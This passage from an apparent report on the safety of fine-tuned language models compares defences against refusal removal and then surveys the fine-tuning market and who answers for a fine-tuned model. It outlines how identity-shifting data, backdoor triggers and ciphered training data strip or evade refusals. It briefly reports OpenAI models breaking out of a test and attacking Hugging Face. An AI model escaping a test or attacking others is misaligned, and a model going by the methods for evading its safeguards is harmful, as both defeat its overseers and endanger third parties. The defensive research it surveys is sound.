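In cybersecurity, an attacker may not need to remove a model's refusals. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 tasks, some of which asked for analysis of a software flaw and others for a demonstration or a working attack. Three of the models were open and in their original form. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five tasks, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten and GLM 5.3 refused none. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration or an attack, including 157 lower-risk requests for demonstrations. The open and closed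 models ran in different software, which may explain some of this gap but, given its size, probably not all of it.

### How much risk do altered models add?

People who see a growing danger emphasise how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Estimates of the lag vary with the measure. Epoch AI puts it at about four months, and the Financial Times gives a historical range of six to twelve months. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* cites a UK AI Security Institute study that found a lag of a few months in cybersecurity. If any of these estimates is right, a closed provider's filters and account bans delay wide access to a dangerous ability by at most a year, unless developers of open models hold that ability back.

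In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a developer can't recall a dangerous model after releasing its weights, and that biology may favour attackers. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning them, but he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

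Amodei was responding to a dispute that began in July 2026, when the release of Kimi K3 led some US officials to consider restricting Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customer control. He rejected its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business from cheaper rivals. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest, since they sell open models or the chips that run them.

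The argument that removing safeguards adds little risk relies partly on what attackers can already get elsewhere. The automated tool's creator compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use. The OpenAI study supports a narrower claim, that gpt-oss added little beyond what other AI models already offered. It did not compare people who had a model with people who had only books and the internet, so it can't show how much AI models add to those sources.

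*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would miss the underlying problem, because Qi and colleagues also removed a closed model's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe by default. But the provider of a closed model can still block a fine-tuned version or stop offering fine-tuning, which the developer of an open model can't do after release.

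Models that refuse less also have lawful uses. NPR's interviewees mention cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with a commercial model, but its safeguards blocked them, so they switched to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model. This is good evidence that strict refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for removing safeguards, because nothing in the account suggests that anyone had altered GLM 5.2.

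The Hugging Face case also shows why the answer may differ by field. A cybersecurity defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and can often repair it within days, whereas a defender who learns of a new biological threat may still need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. A small increase in an attacker's ability could therefore matter much more in biology. The published worst-case evidence for open models in that field still comes mainly from a model released in 2025.

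## Safeguards and how well they hold

A provider that fine-tunes and hosts a customer's model can act at four points. It can screen the customer and the data before training, limit what training does to the weights, test and repair the finished model, and filter inputs and outputs during use. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can skip all four, so its developer has to build in any protection before release. Most published defences act at only one point. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

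### Screening before training

OpenAI has asked some customers for identity documents, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. Both OpenAI and Microsoft also scan training files for harmful content. Scanning catches openly harmful examples, but a model can learn harmful behavior from examples that look harmless. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on identity-shifting conversations that contained nothing prohibited removed most of its refusals.

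Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, instead score each training example by its predicted effect on refusals. They take a harmful request and compare the model's raw scores for two possible first tokens of the answer:

S = (score of "I") − (score of "Sure")

"I" typically begins a refusal and "Sure" typically begins compliance, so a high S means the model is likely to refuse. In simplified form, the harm score of a training example x is

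h(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S

where L is the training loss. Training moves the weights against the gradient of L, so a positive h predicts that learning the example will lower S. Suppose a model had two weights, with ∇L = (−3, 2) and ∇S = (1, 4). Then h is 5, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by (0.03, −0.02) and lowers S by 0.05.

The provider first fine-tunes the model on the whole file and runs a safety test. If the model passes, the provider can release it. If it fails, the program computes the score h for every example, estimates a cut-off from the spread of the scores, removes the examples that score above it, and trains the starting model again on the rest. The program can adjust the cut-off and repeat. If no version passes both the safety test and a test of how well it does the task, the provider rejects the job.

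The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 examples that weaken refusals. The table gives the harmful compliance rate after training, in percent.

| Safeguard | With openly harmful examples | With identity-shifting examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 75 |
| OpenAI's Moderation filter | 75 | 29 |
| Llama Guard, Meta's filter | 7 | 53 |
| GradShield | 1 | 1 |

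GradShield did not reduce summarisation quality. On four other tasks it kept harmful compliance at 5% or below, and task scores ranged from three points lower to four points higher than without it. Three other models, with 3 to 7 billion weights, complied with at most 1% of harmful requests. The Moderation result covers only the filter. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also tests finished models, so a job that passed the filter could still fail those tests.

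Computing the scores takes about as long as one pass through the data, or 25% of the training time for a four-pass job. A job that fails the first safety test also needs a second training run, which brings the total to a little over twice the original time. Jobs that pass the first time need no extra time beyond the test.

Hu and colleagues assume that the safety test is accurate, and they exclude backdoors and ciphers from their claims. That exclusion is large because Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can encode harmful training data so that standard checks miss it. The main experiments by Hu and colleagues all include examples known to weaken refusals, so they provide weaker evidence about a wholly harmless file, where the damage may be spread thinly over thousands of examples.

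### Limiting what training can change

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, but a fixed penalty applies equally to harmful and harmless examples. If it is weak, refusals may still disappear, and if it is strong, the model may not learn the task. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the penalty with the estimated risk of each training batch:

loss = (1 − β) · L_task + β · L_KL

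β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

L_KL measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, and s is a risk score between 0 and 1. If β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with a risk score of 0.05 gets a β of 0.14 and trains almost normally. A batch with a risk score of 0.95 gets a β of 0.86, so most of the loss pulls the model back towards the starting model.

The risk score comes either from a small classifier that reads the starting model's internal state after the prompt, before the model writes anything, or from a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, that rates written answers for harm. The classifier takes less compute, but the second model can catch problems that depend on an answer's wording. Both run only during training, so they don't slow down the deployed model.

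The team trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful questions and answers for 20 passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful compliance to between 96% and 97% in every model. With the adaptive penalty, the final rates were between 1.7% and 9.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 0.3% before training to 3.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 4.1% to 5.7%.

An older method with a fixed constraint did nearly as well, with rates between 4.3% and 14.0%, and tied with the adaptive penalty on one model. The difference is probably small because every example in the set-up was harmful, which keeps the risk score high and makes the adaptive penalty work much like a strong fixed one.

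The two methods differed more clearly in a backdoor experiment. Half the training examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other half taught it to comply when a trigger phrase appeared. With the trigger, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 92% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 21% with the fixed constraint and 3.7% with the adaptive penalty. Even with the adaptive penalty, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 18%, and in a separate identity-shifting test, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose from 3.4% before training to 16% after.

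Goel and colleagues describe performance on ordinary tasks as competitive. The experiment with only harmful data can't show how much the penalty hinders learning a useful task, because the data doesn't contain one. They also report that refusals survive harmless fine-tuning, but it is unclear how much the risk score contributes to that result. The lists and calculations that weakened safety so much in He and colleagues' tests contain no harmful intent, so they might get a low score and a light penalty.

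### Replaying safety examples

Another approach reminds the model of its refusals during training. Alssum and colleagues tested several methods of this kind, and dark experience replay gave the best balance of safety and task performance. Its loss penalises drift from the starting model's stored token scores, z:

loss = L_task + λ · mean of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the new model's scores on a stored safety prompt x. InstructReplay protects instruction following in a similar way. Here the stored examples amounted to 5% of the task data, or 250 for mathematics and sentiment analysis and 500 for code.

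The team started from a version of Llama-2-7B without Meta's safety training and did their own with 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on each task for three passes, first with clean data and then with data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Each cell shows the percentage for ordinary fine-tuning, followed by the percentage with replay.

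| Training data | Harmful compliance | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, clean | 66.0 → 0.5 | 24.8 → 22.0 |
| Mathematics, 10% harmful | 76.7 → 2.3 | 22.4 → 20.8 |
| Sentiment, clean | 6.2 → 0.7 | 95.4 → 94.4 |
| Sentiment, 10% harmful | 78.3 → 5.9 | 94.5 → 94.3 |
| Python code, clean | 46.4 → 0.5 | 20.7 → 18.9 |
| Python code, 10% harmful | 86.9 → 1.7 | 20.1 → 19.5 |

The largest loss in task performance was 2.8 points in mathematics, or about one in nine of the problems the model would otherwise have solved. Replay also made the model overcautious. After mathematics training with 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. For code, replay raised the figure from 0.9% to 16.1%. A hospital or a security firm would notice this quickly, because its customers ask many legitimate questions that sound alarming.

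A method called learning without forgetting caused fewer needless refusals (3.0% in mathematics). It stores no safety examples and instead keeps the model's internal state on the task data close to the starting model's. But when the harmful share of the training data rose from 10% to 20%, harmful compliance rose from 2.7% to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% under replay. At the 10% share, replay worked nearly as well with 50 stored examples as with 250 (3.5% harmful compliance against 2.3%).

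The improvement may be smaller for a commercial model. After fine-tuning on clean mathematics data, this Llama 2 model complied with 66% of harmful requests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 7.6% after five passes over a similar dataset. The Llama 2 model's home-made safety training was probably easier to lose than Meta's.

Longer training also weakens these defences. Zhang and colleagues tested four older methods that add safety examples in some form. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples with safety examples mixed in, harmful compliance was 25% after five passes and 65% after 20. The strongest of the four methods, DeepAlign, trains the model to refuse even after the beginning of a harmful answer, so that refusals depend less on the opening words. With DeepAlign, harmful compliance rose from 4.6% to 26.4%. When the training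 data was harmless database queries, it rose from 10.8% to 25.0% with DeepAlign and from 28.5% to 45.0% without any defence.

The best balance between the safety examples and the task also varied by task, so a setting that works for code may protect refusals poorly in a model trained for mathematics.

### Testing and repairing the finished model

A safety test on the finished model can catch damage whatever its cause, but only for the kinds of request in the test. After ordinary fine-tuning on Goel and colleagues' backdoor data, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 4.7% of harmful requests without the trigger and 92% with it. A provider that didn't know the trigger would have found little wrong in testing. Tests by category, such as OpenAI's, help detect damage that is worse in some categories than others, but they don't solve the problem of unknown triggers.

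If a model fails, the provider can reject it or try to repair it. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) did so with one, a question about how to bypass system security checks followed by a short refusal. They trained the damaged model on it for ten passes.

A selection program chose the example from 256 candidates. Leaving out a term that stabilises the search, it looks for the example that minimises

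KL(starting ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(fine-tuned ‖ repaired) on task requests

The first part favours examples that restore the starting model's refusals, and the second favours examples that preserve what the model learned from fine-tuning. The table shows the results, in percentages, of repairing models trained on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Harmful compliance at start | After fine-tuning | After repair | Task score before and after repair |
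|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 97.3 → 97.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.2 | 17.0 | 85.3 → 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 99.4 | 10.3 | 99.1 → 99.1 |

The team also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, which required at least ten examples. Fine-tuning on harmless database queries had raised harmful compliance from 0% to 12.4%. The repair brought it back to 0%, while the task score fell from 100% to 99.8%.

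Training on one example of a refusal can be enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, because different refusals push the weights in similar directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 directions account for 92% of the squared size of the safety gradient. The choice of example still matters. One Llama 2 model complied with 95.2% of harmful requests before this training, 0% after training on a general refusal, and 16.4% after training on a refusal to help with malware. Adding more safety examples improved safety little and noticeably reduced task performance.

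These results are remarkable for so little training, but the team's tests of database queries, general knowledge and conversation quality could miss a likely side effect, the refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Mistral and Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests after the repair than before any fine-tuning, so they may have become more inclined to refuse in general. The repair also lasts only until the next training run, so it has to be done after all other training.

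### Filters in use

Input and output filters are separate software, so fine-tuning the model doesn't weaken them. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day, 200 of them harmful, and its fine-tuned model complies with 30% of the harmful ones. A filter that catches 90% of the resulting 60 harmful answers lets six through. If it also blocks 1% of the answers to harmless requests, it stops about 1,000 legitimate answers a day.

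The calculation assumes that the filter can read the answer and was built to detect that kind of harm. A model trained to answer in a cipher could evade a filter designed for plain text. A filter built to catch prohibited content may also miss bad medical advice in a polite, confident answer, so it gives limited protection against emergent misalignment.

### One defence, several different scores

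Different teams get very different results from the same defences. With SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training file, harmful compliance was 5.8% in a mathematics experiment by Alssum and colleagues and 93% in a summarisation experiment by Hu and colleagues. Both teams trained with LoRA for three passes on data that was about a tenth harmful, but they used different models and harmful examples, and Hu and colleagues used twice the learning rate.

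Results for Lisa, which alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, vary almost as much. With Lisa, harmful compliance was 1.8% in the same mathematics experiment but 63–69% when Goel and colleagues trained models entirely on harmful data. In both cases, the team's own preferred method did better overall. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the others, so independent comparisons would be more reliable than the rankings in these papers.

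*Safety at One Shot* reports a baseline harmful compliance rate of 18.5% for Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary training on database queries, while the other study by Zhang and colleagues reports 28.5%. The corresponding rates for mathematics and for the other two models match exactly, so one of these figures is probably a typing error.

Most of the models in these experiments have between 2 and 8 billion weights, and all are at least a year old. Most of the simulated attackers also use a fixed method. *Safety at One Shot* tested one attack on its own repair, which planted a harmful answer to the exact question used in the safety example, and the repair still brought Llama's rate to 0%. But a real attacker could study a provider's defence for weeks and keep changing the data until an attack worked.

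### When the weights are public

A company that deploys an open-weight model can apply every safeguard described above to its own version, but an attacker won't apply them. Developers have therefore tried to make the released weights themselves hard to misuse.

Tamper-resistant training tries to preserve refusals through later fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two versions. The first, TAR, simulates an attack at each training step by fine-tuning the current weights θ on harmful data for several steps. It then measures how harmful the attacked model has become and adjusts θ so that the next attack achieves less:

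loss = mean over attacks of L_refuse(attack(θ)) + λ · L_keep(θ)

L_refuse is low if the attacked model still prefers refusals, and L_keep preserves ordinary behaviour. The second method, SEAM, is meant to make an attack destroy the model's usefulness. Its loss includes the cosine similarity between the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers. Training pushes this similarity towards −1, so that a step towards harmful answers also makes ordinary answers less competent.

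When Kuo and colleagues re-tested these safeguards in May 2026, simple attacks raised harmful compliance from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Other tests of tamper resistance have had similar results. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing tamper-resistance defences, cites a finding that developers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in outside tests the best withstood only several hundred. In the toolkit's own stress tests, defences added during safety training largely failed.

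A more durable option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training data. Tamper-resistant training tries to keep a model from complying with harmful requests, while data filtering makes its answers less likely to be correct if it does comply. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

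The filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, and over 90% of documents pass because they contain too few of these terms. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. Filtering increased the compute used for training by less than 1%. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage.

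The filtered models had little of the targeted knowledge, and attempts to restore it with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on biothreat-related text had limited success. They were more than ten times as resistant to such training as models with the best defences added after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but related ones could suffer because a strict blocklist could also remove text that a medical company would want its model to know.

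The filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge, but an attacker could supply it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and the models could still use it. Adding circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

The tests used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, so they don't measure how much filtering would hinder someone in a laboratory. The models were also small and were trained on less than a tenth as much text as was used to pre-train Olmo 3. Larger models may infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining text. Filtering is still the best-supported of these defences against later fine-tuning, but it does little about harms that need no special knowledge, such as scams or harassment.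 A downstream developer can't add filtering to a finished model and can only choose a starting model whose training data was already filtered.

### A checklist for downstream developers

The experiments support the following routine for a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use.

1. **Measure the starting model first.** Record its task score, its harmful compliance rate and how often it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Keep the same requests, judge and settings for every later test.
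2. **Check the training file by filter and by hand.** A filter finds openly harmful examples. A person should also look for wrong advice, instructions to obey every order, and requests that the starting model would have refused.
3. **Include safety examples from the start.** About 5% of the size of the task data is a reasonable first try. Add harmless requests that sound dangerous, with helpful answers, to limit overcaution, and adjust the share for each task.
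4. **Save copies during training and test them.** Stop when the task score levels off, since refusals often continue to weaken and defences wear down in longer runs.
5. **Test the final version broadly.** Cover every category of harmful request that matters to the business, as well as open questions unrelated to the task. Read some of the answers, and repeat the training with another random seed if a small difference would affect the decision.
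6. **Repair with a few general refusals if necessary.** Then run all the tests again, including those for harmless requests, and don't train further without repeating the repair and the tests.
7. **Put filters around the deployed model.** Measure how many legitimate answers they block, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

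## Who still offers fine-tuning, and who uses it

OpenAI is closing the self-serve fine-tuning service that researchers used for many of the experiments described so far. As of 2026, Microsoft, Google and Amazon still sell fine-tuning for some closed models, though Microsoft mostly limits it to existing customers. New customers have more choice among open-weight models, which several companies will fine-tune on their own hardware for a fee.

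### How OpenAI opened its service and then closed it

OpenAI first offered fine-tuning for GPT-3, and in August 2023 it opened the self-serve service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). One customer, the job site Indeed, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy suited them. This let Indeed shorten its prompts by 80%, and the number of these messages it sent rose from fewer than a million a month to about 20 million. OpenAI predicted at the time that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models.

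Two years later, OpenAI began to withdraw the service. The table combines the steps OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 with the retirement dates in its *Deprecations* and later updates.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
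| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with all fine-tuned versions |

The choice of models was already small. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed three versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised and preference training, GPT-4o for training with images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. No other model was listed for reinforcement fine-tuning, so customers probably lost that method in October, more than two months before the final training date.

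OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted passage doesn't mention safety. One participant in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that the company was short of computing power but gave no evidence.

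Prices support the claim about cost. OpenAI initially charged $3.75 per million input tokens to use a fine-tuned GPT-4o, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o is GPT-6 Luna, which cost $0.10 per million on 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). If fine-tuning shortens a prompt from 2,900 tokens to 100, the short prompt costs $0.000375 on the fine-tuned GPT-4o at these prices, while the long one costs $0.00029 on GPT-6 Luna, even without a discount for repeated text. A company would still have to check that the cheaper model does the job as well.

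The claim about falling demand is harder to judge. The newest general-purpose model on OpenAI's August list dated from April 2025, so customers had to choose between fine-tuning an old model and prompting a much newer one. Some may have stopped fine-tuning because they wanted the newer model, and might have fine-tuned GPT-5.5 if OpenAI had allowed it.

### When the starting model retires

A fine-tuned model on OpenAI's service lasts only as long as its starting model. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on 6 January 2027 can use it for eight days. Because OpenAI keeps the weights, customers can't move the model to another host. They can reuse their training data to fine-tune a different model, but any software that still calls the old one gets an error. In the forum thread, a customer with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted.

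OpenAI also gave short notice. It promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable, and at least three months for specialised variants. It announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, exactly three months ahead, and doesn't explain why in its list of retirements. Developers can sometimes keep using a retired model by buying dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales staff.

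Three months may be too little time to recover the cost of training. In the earlier example with discounted prompts, the training paid for itself after about 1.8 million calls, or six months at 10,000 calls a day. At that rate, a company that finished training on the day of OpenAI's announcement would make only about 920,000 calls before the shutdown.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, keeps fine-tuned versions available longer. In June 2026, it scheduled the ordinary versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to retire in October, but planned to let existing customers keep fine-tuning these models until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned versions until October 2027. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would therefore remain available nine months longer from Microsoft than from OpenAI.

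This helps few of the customers who are leaving OpenAI, because they would need to retrain the model on Microsoft's service, where most would be new customers. Under the June schedule, new customers could fine-tune GPT-4.1 only until 14 October, the same day OpenAI announced its retirement.

### What other providers sell

Microsoft also lists GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning, so at least one GPT-5 model can be fine-tuned outside OpenAI, but only by invitation. According to Microsoft, its cloud has also offered supervised fine-tuning of two open-weight models, Mistral's Ministral-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, as a preview. Customers don't need to rent or manage any hardware to fine-tune these two models.

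In November 2026, Microsoft went further and said it would license the weights of its own models to customers who want to fine-tune them. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* compares this to open-weight release but suggests licensing could offer greater security and control. Microsoft can choose who receives the weights and set conditions in a contract. It probably can't see what a customer does with them unless the contract provides for that.

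Sawers reports that, as of May 2026, businesses could also use managed services to fine-tune Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers. He doesn't say which versions of Gemini or Claude were available. This matters to buyers because a service can stay open while its models grow old, as OpenAI's did for years.

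Several other companies host the training of open-weight models:

- **Thinking Machines Lab**, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched Tinker in 2025. As Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes it, customers supply the data and write the training program, including the loss and rewards, and the company runs the computation.
- **Together AI** has a similar service for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* promises customers models that they own.
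- **Snowflake**, a data-storage company, opened a public preview in November 2026. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* covers supervised and reinforcement training, either with LoRA or with all the weights.

These services give customers more control over the training method than OpenAI's did, because customers can write their own loss function. A company could choose whether to add the safety replay or adaptive penalties described earlier, which a fixed menu of training methods may not allow.

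Thinking Machines Lab is also developing models meant for further training. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the lab's Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. On an investment-analysis task, the model needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning to reach the level its predecessor reached after 200. In another demonstration, Inkling 2 Small ran the fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-4B. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes, which took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. Qwen3.5-4B's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%. These results come from the developer, and a lower prediction error doesn't show whether the model still follows instructions or refuses harmful requests.

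### How many companies fine-tune

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell fine-tuning, and they count different things. OpenAI's figure of hundreds of thousands of models covers August 2023 to April 2024. That is very roughly a hundred models per organisation, so many must have been trial runs that never reached a user. Microsoft's figure is more recent and a better measure of actual use. The company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. That averages at least about 2 billion tokens per customer, assuming two trillion tokens and 999 customers, though a few heavy users could account for most of the total.

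The two companies counted different models on different services, so the difference between thousands of organisations and hundreds of customers doesn't show a decline. The earlier counts of altered models on Hugging Face don't measure business use.

Spending on specialised models is indirect evidence of interest in fine-tuning. In July 2026, Fireworks AI, which hosts and fine-tunes open-weight models for customers including Uber and Shopify, said its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, according to Inc. Russia (2026). That figure includes revenue from running models as well as training them. In November, the security company Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Applied Compute, whose platform lets businesses train and run their own models, for $4.5 billion. The price reflects what the buyer expects the business to become, so it doesn't measure how many companies fine-tune today.

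People in the industry disagree about why the market has been small. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant quoted by Sawers, says fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with improving prompts, tools and quality control. Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* argues that a few companies, such as the coding-software makers Cursor and Cognition, train models continuously on feedback from their own products, while nearly everyone else improves the software around the model. Thinking Machines Lab blames poor tools and says companies would fine-tune more if it were cheaper and easier.

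Each explanation suits the commercial interest of the person giving it. Arize sells software for testing and monitoring AI systems, and Thinking Machines Lab sells model training. The split Arize describes is plausible, but its claim that 99% of companies belong in the second group appears to be a figure of speech. Growth at hosts such as Together AI and Tinker over the next year would be a better test of these explanations, provided the hosts publish how many customers keep a fine-tuned model in use.

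### What it costs to keep a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuning project can be expensive even when a single training run is cheap. The CTO Advisor's *CoreWeave's Second Trick* (2026), by a consultant who runs his own experiments, describes repeated rounds of preparing data, training, testing and diagnosing faults. In some rounds, the test scores improved while the model got worse. A price of a few hundred dollars for one successful run excludes the cost of the failed runs and of the people needed to detect the failures.

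Hosting can cost more than training. The CTO Advisor found that cloud services often require dedicated capacity for a customised model, so the customer pays for a server even when it is idle. Suppose the server costs $5 an hour, or $120 a day, and a general-purpose model would cost $0.002 per call. The fine-tuned model becomes cheaper only above 60,000 calls a day. At 10,000 calls a day, each call costs $0.012, six times the price of the general-purpose model. Customers may avoid this charge if their provider can run many LoRA files on one shared model.

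When a better base model appears, a company that wants to move its fine-tuning to it has to train the new version, adapt the prompt and repeat all its tests. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which its owner must keep adapting as the original changes. A company that skips the upgrade may end up maintaining a specialised model that performs no better than an ordinary new one with a good prompt.

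Because of these costs, fine-tuning best suits companies with a stable task and a lot of traffic. Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, told a conference in November 2026 that a new product should start with an expensive general model to lower the technical risk. He estimated that monthly AI costs can reach $10,000 to $100,000 once a service has 10,000 to 100,000 users, and said that adapting a cheaper model then makes sense. He suggested using the adapted model for routine work, such as sorting documents and handling customer requests, and keeping a stronger model for unusual cases. Fireworks profits if companies follow this advice, but his reasoning matches the break-even calculation for long prompts.

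Specialised work can justify the expense with fewer users. OpenAI and SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, spent a few weeks fine-tuning GPT-4 on Korean customer-service conversations. OpenAI reported that summary quality rose by 35% and satisfaction scores from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning, then worked with OpenAI to train a model more heavily, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Both comparisons used a 2023 model as the baseline, so a company deciding whether to fine-tune now would need to repeat them with a current model.

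Regulated companies have another reason to want control of the model. A bank that must test and approve every model it uses has to repeat that work whenever a provider retires one. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can keep the approved version for as long as it likes. Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) lists the priorities that customers mention most, which include control over their own data and expertise. But running an open-weight model on a rented host doesn't by itself protect a company's data. In autumn 2026, Fireworks disclosed two security breaches in which attackers accessed data belonging to several customers, including Uber and the software company Notion.

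### Where former OpenAI customers may go

OpenAI's withdrawal could push some fine-tuning to places where no provider can monitor it. A company that switches from OpenAI's service to fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own machines loses OpenAI's safety tests and usage monitoring, and may not replace them. This is an inference from what each arrangement allows, because the usage figures above don't cover customers after they leave.

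The loss is smaller if the company uses a hosted service. Together AI, Snowflake and Thinking Machines Lab run the training on their own systems, so they could scan the data and test the finished model as OpenAI does. Whether they do depends on their policies, and a customer who can download the weights could still remove the model's refusals afterwards.

Many customers may also do what OpenAI recommends and return to prompting, which leaves the developer's safety training in place. Suppose that of 100 companies that fine-tuned through OpenAI, 80 switch to prompting, 15 fine-tune a hosted open-weight model and five fine-tune one on their own machines. The number of fine-tuned models falls from 100 to 20, so fewer companies risk accidentally weakening refusals, but the number of models that no outside provider can inspect rises from zero to five. The effect on safety would depend mostly on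 what those five companies do with their models and how carefully they test them.

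## Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Once a company fine-tunes and deploys another developer's model, the model in use is no longer the one the developer tested for safety. The company can run its own tests, but it may not know how the developer trained the starting model or what weaknesses the developer found. The original developer, in turn, can't predict every change that others will make, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*.

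A company may have to answer for a model to a regulator, which can require tests, documents and reports, or to a court, which can order the company to pay for harm. The two are separate, so a company with no duties under a law on AI models can still lose a lawsuit over what its model told a customer.

### Who can find a problem and stop it

The company that profits from a fine-tuned model can't always inspect it fully or withdraw it. Its ability to do so depends mainly on who holds the weights.

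| Arrangement | Who can test the finished model | Who can stop its use | Who earns money from it |
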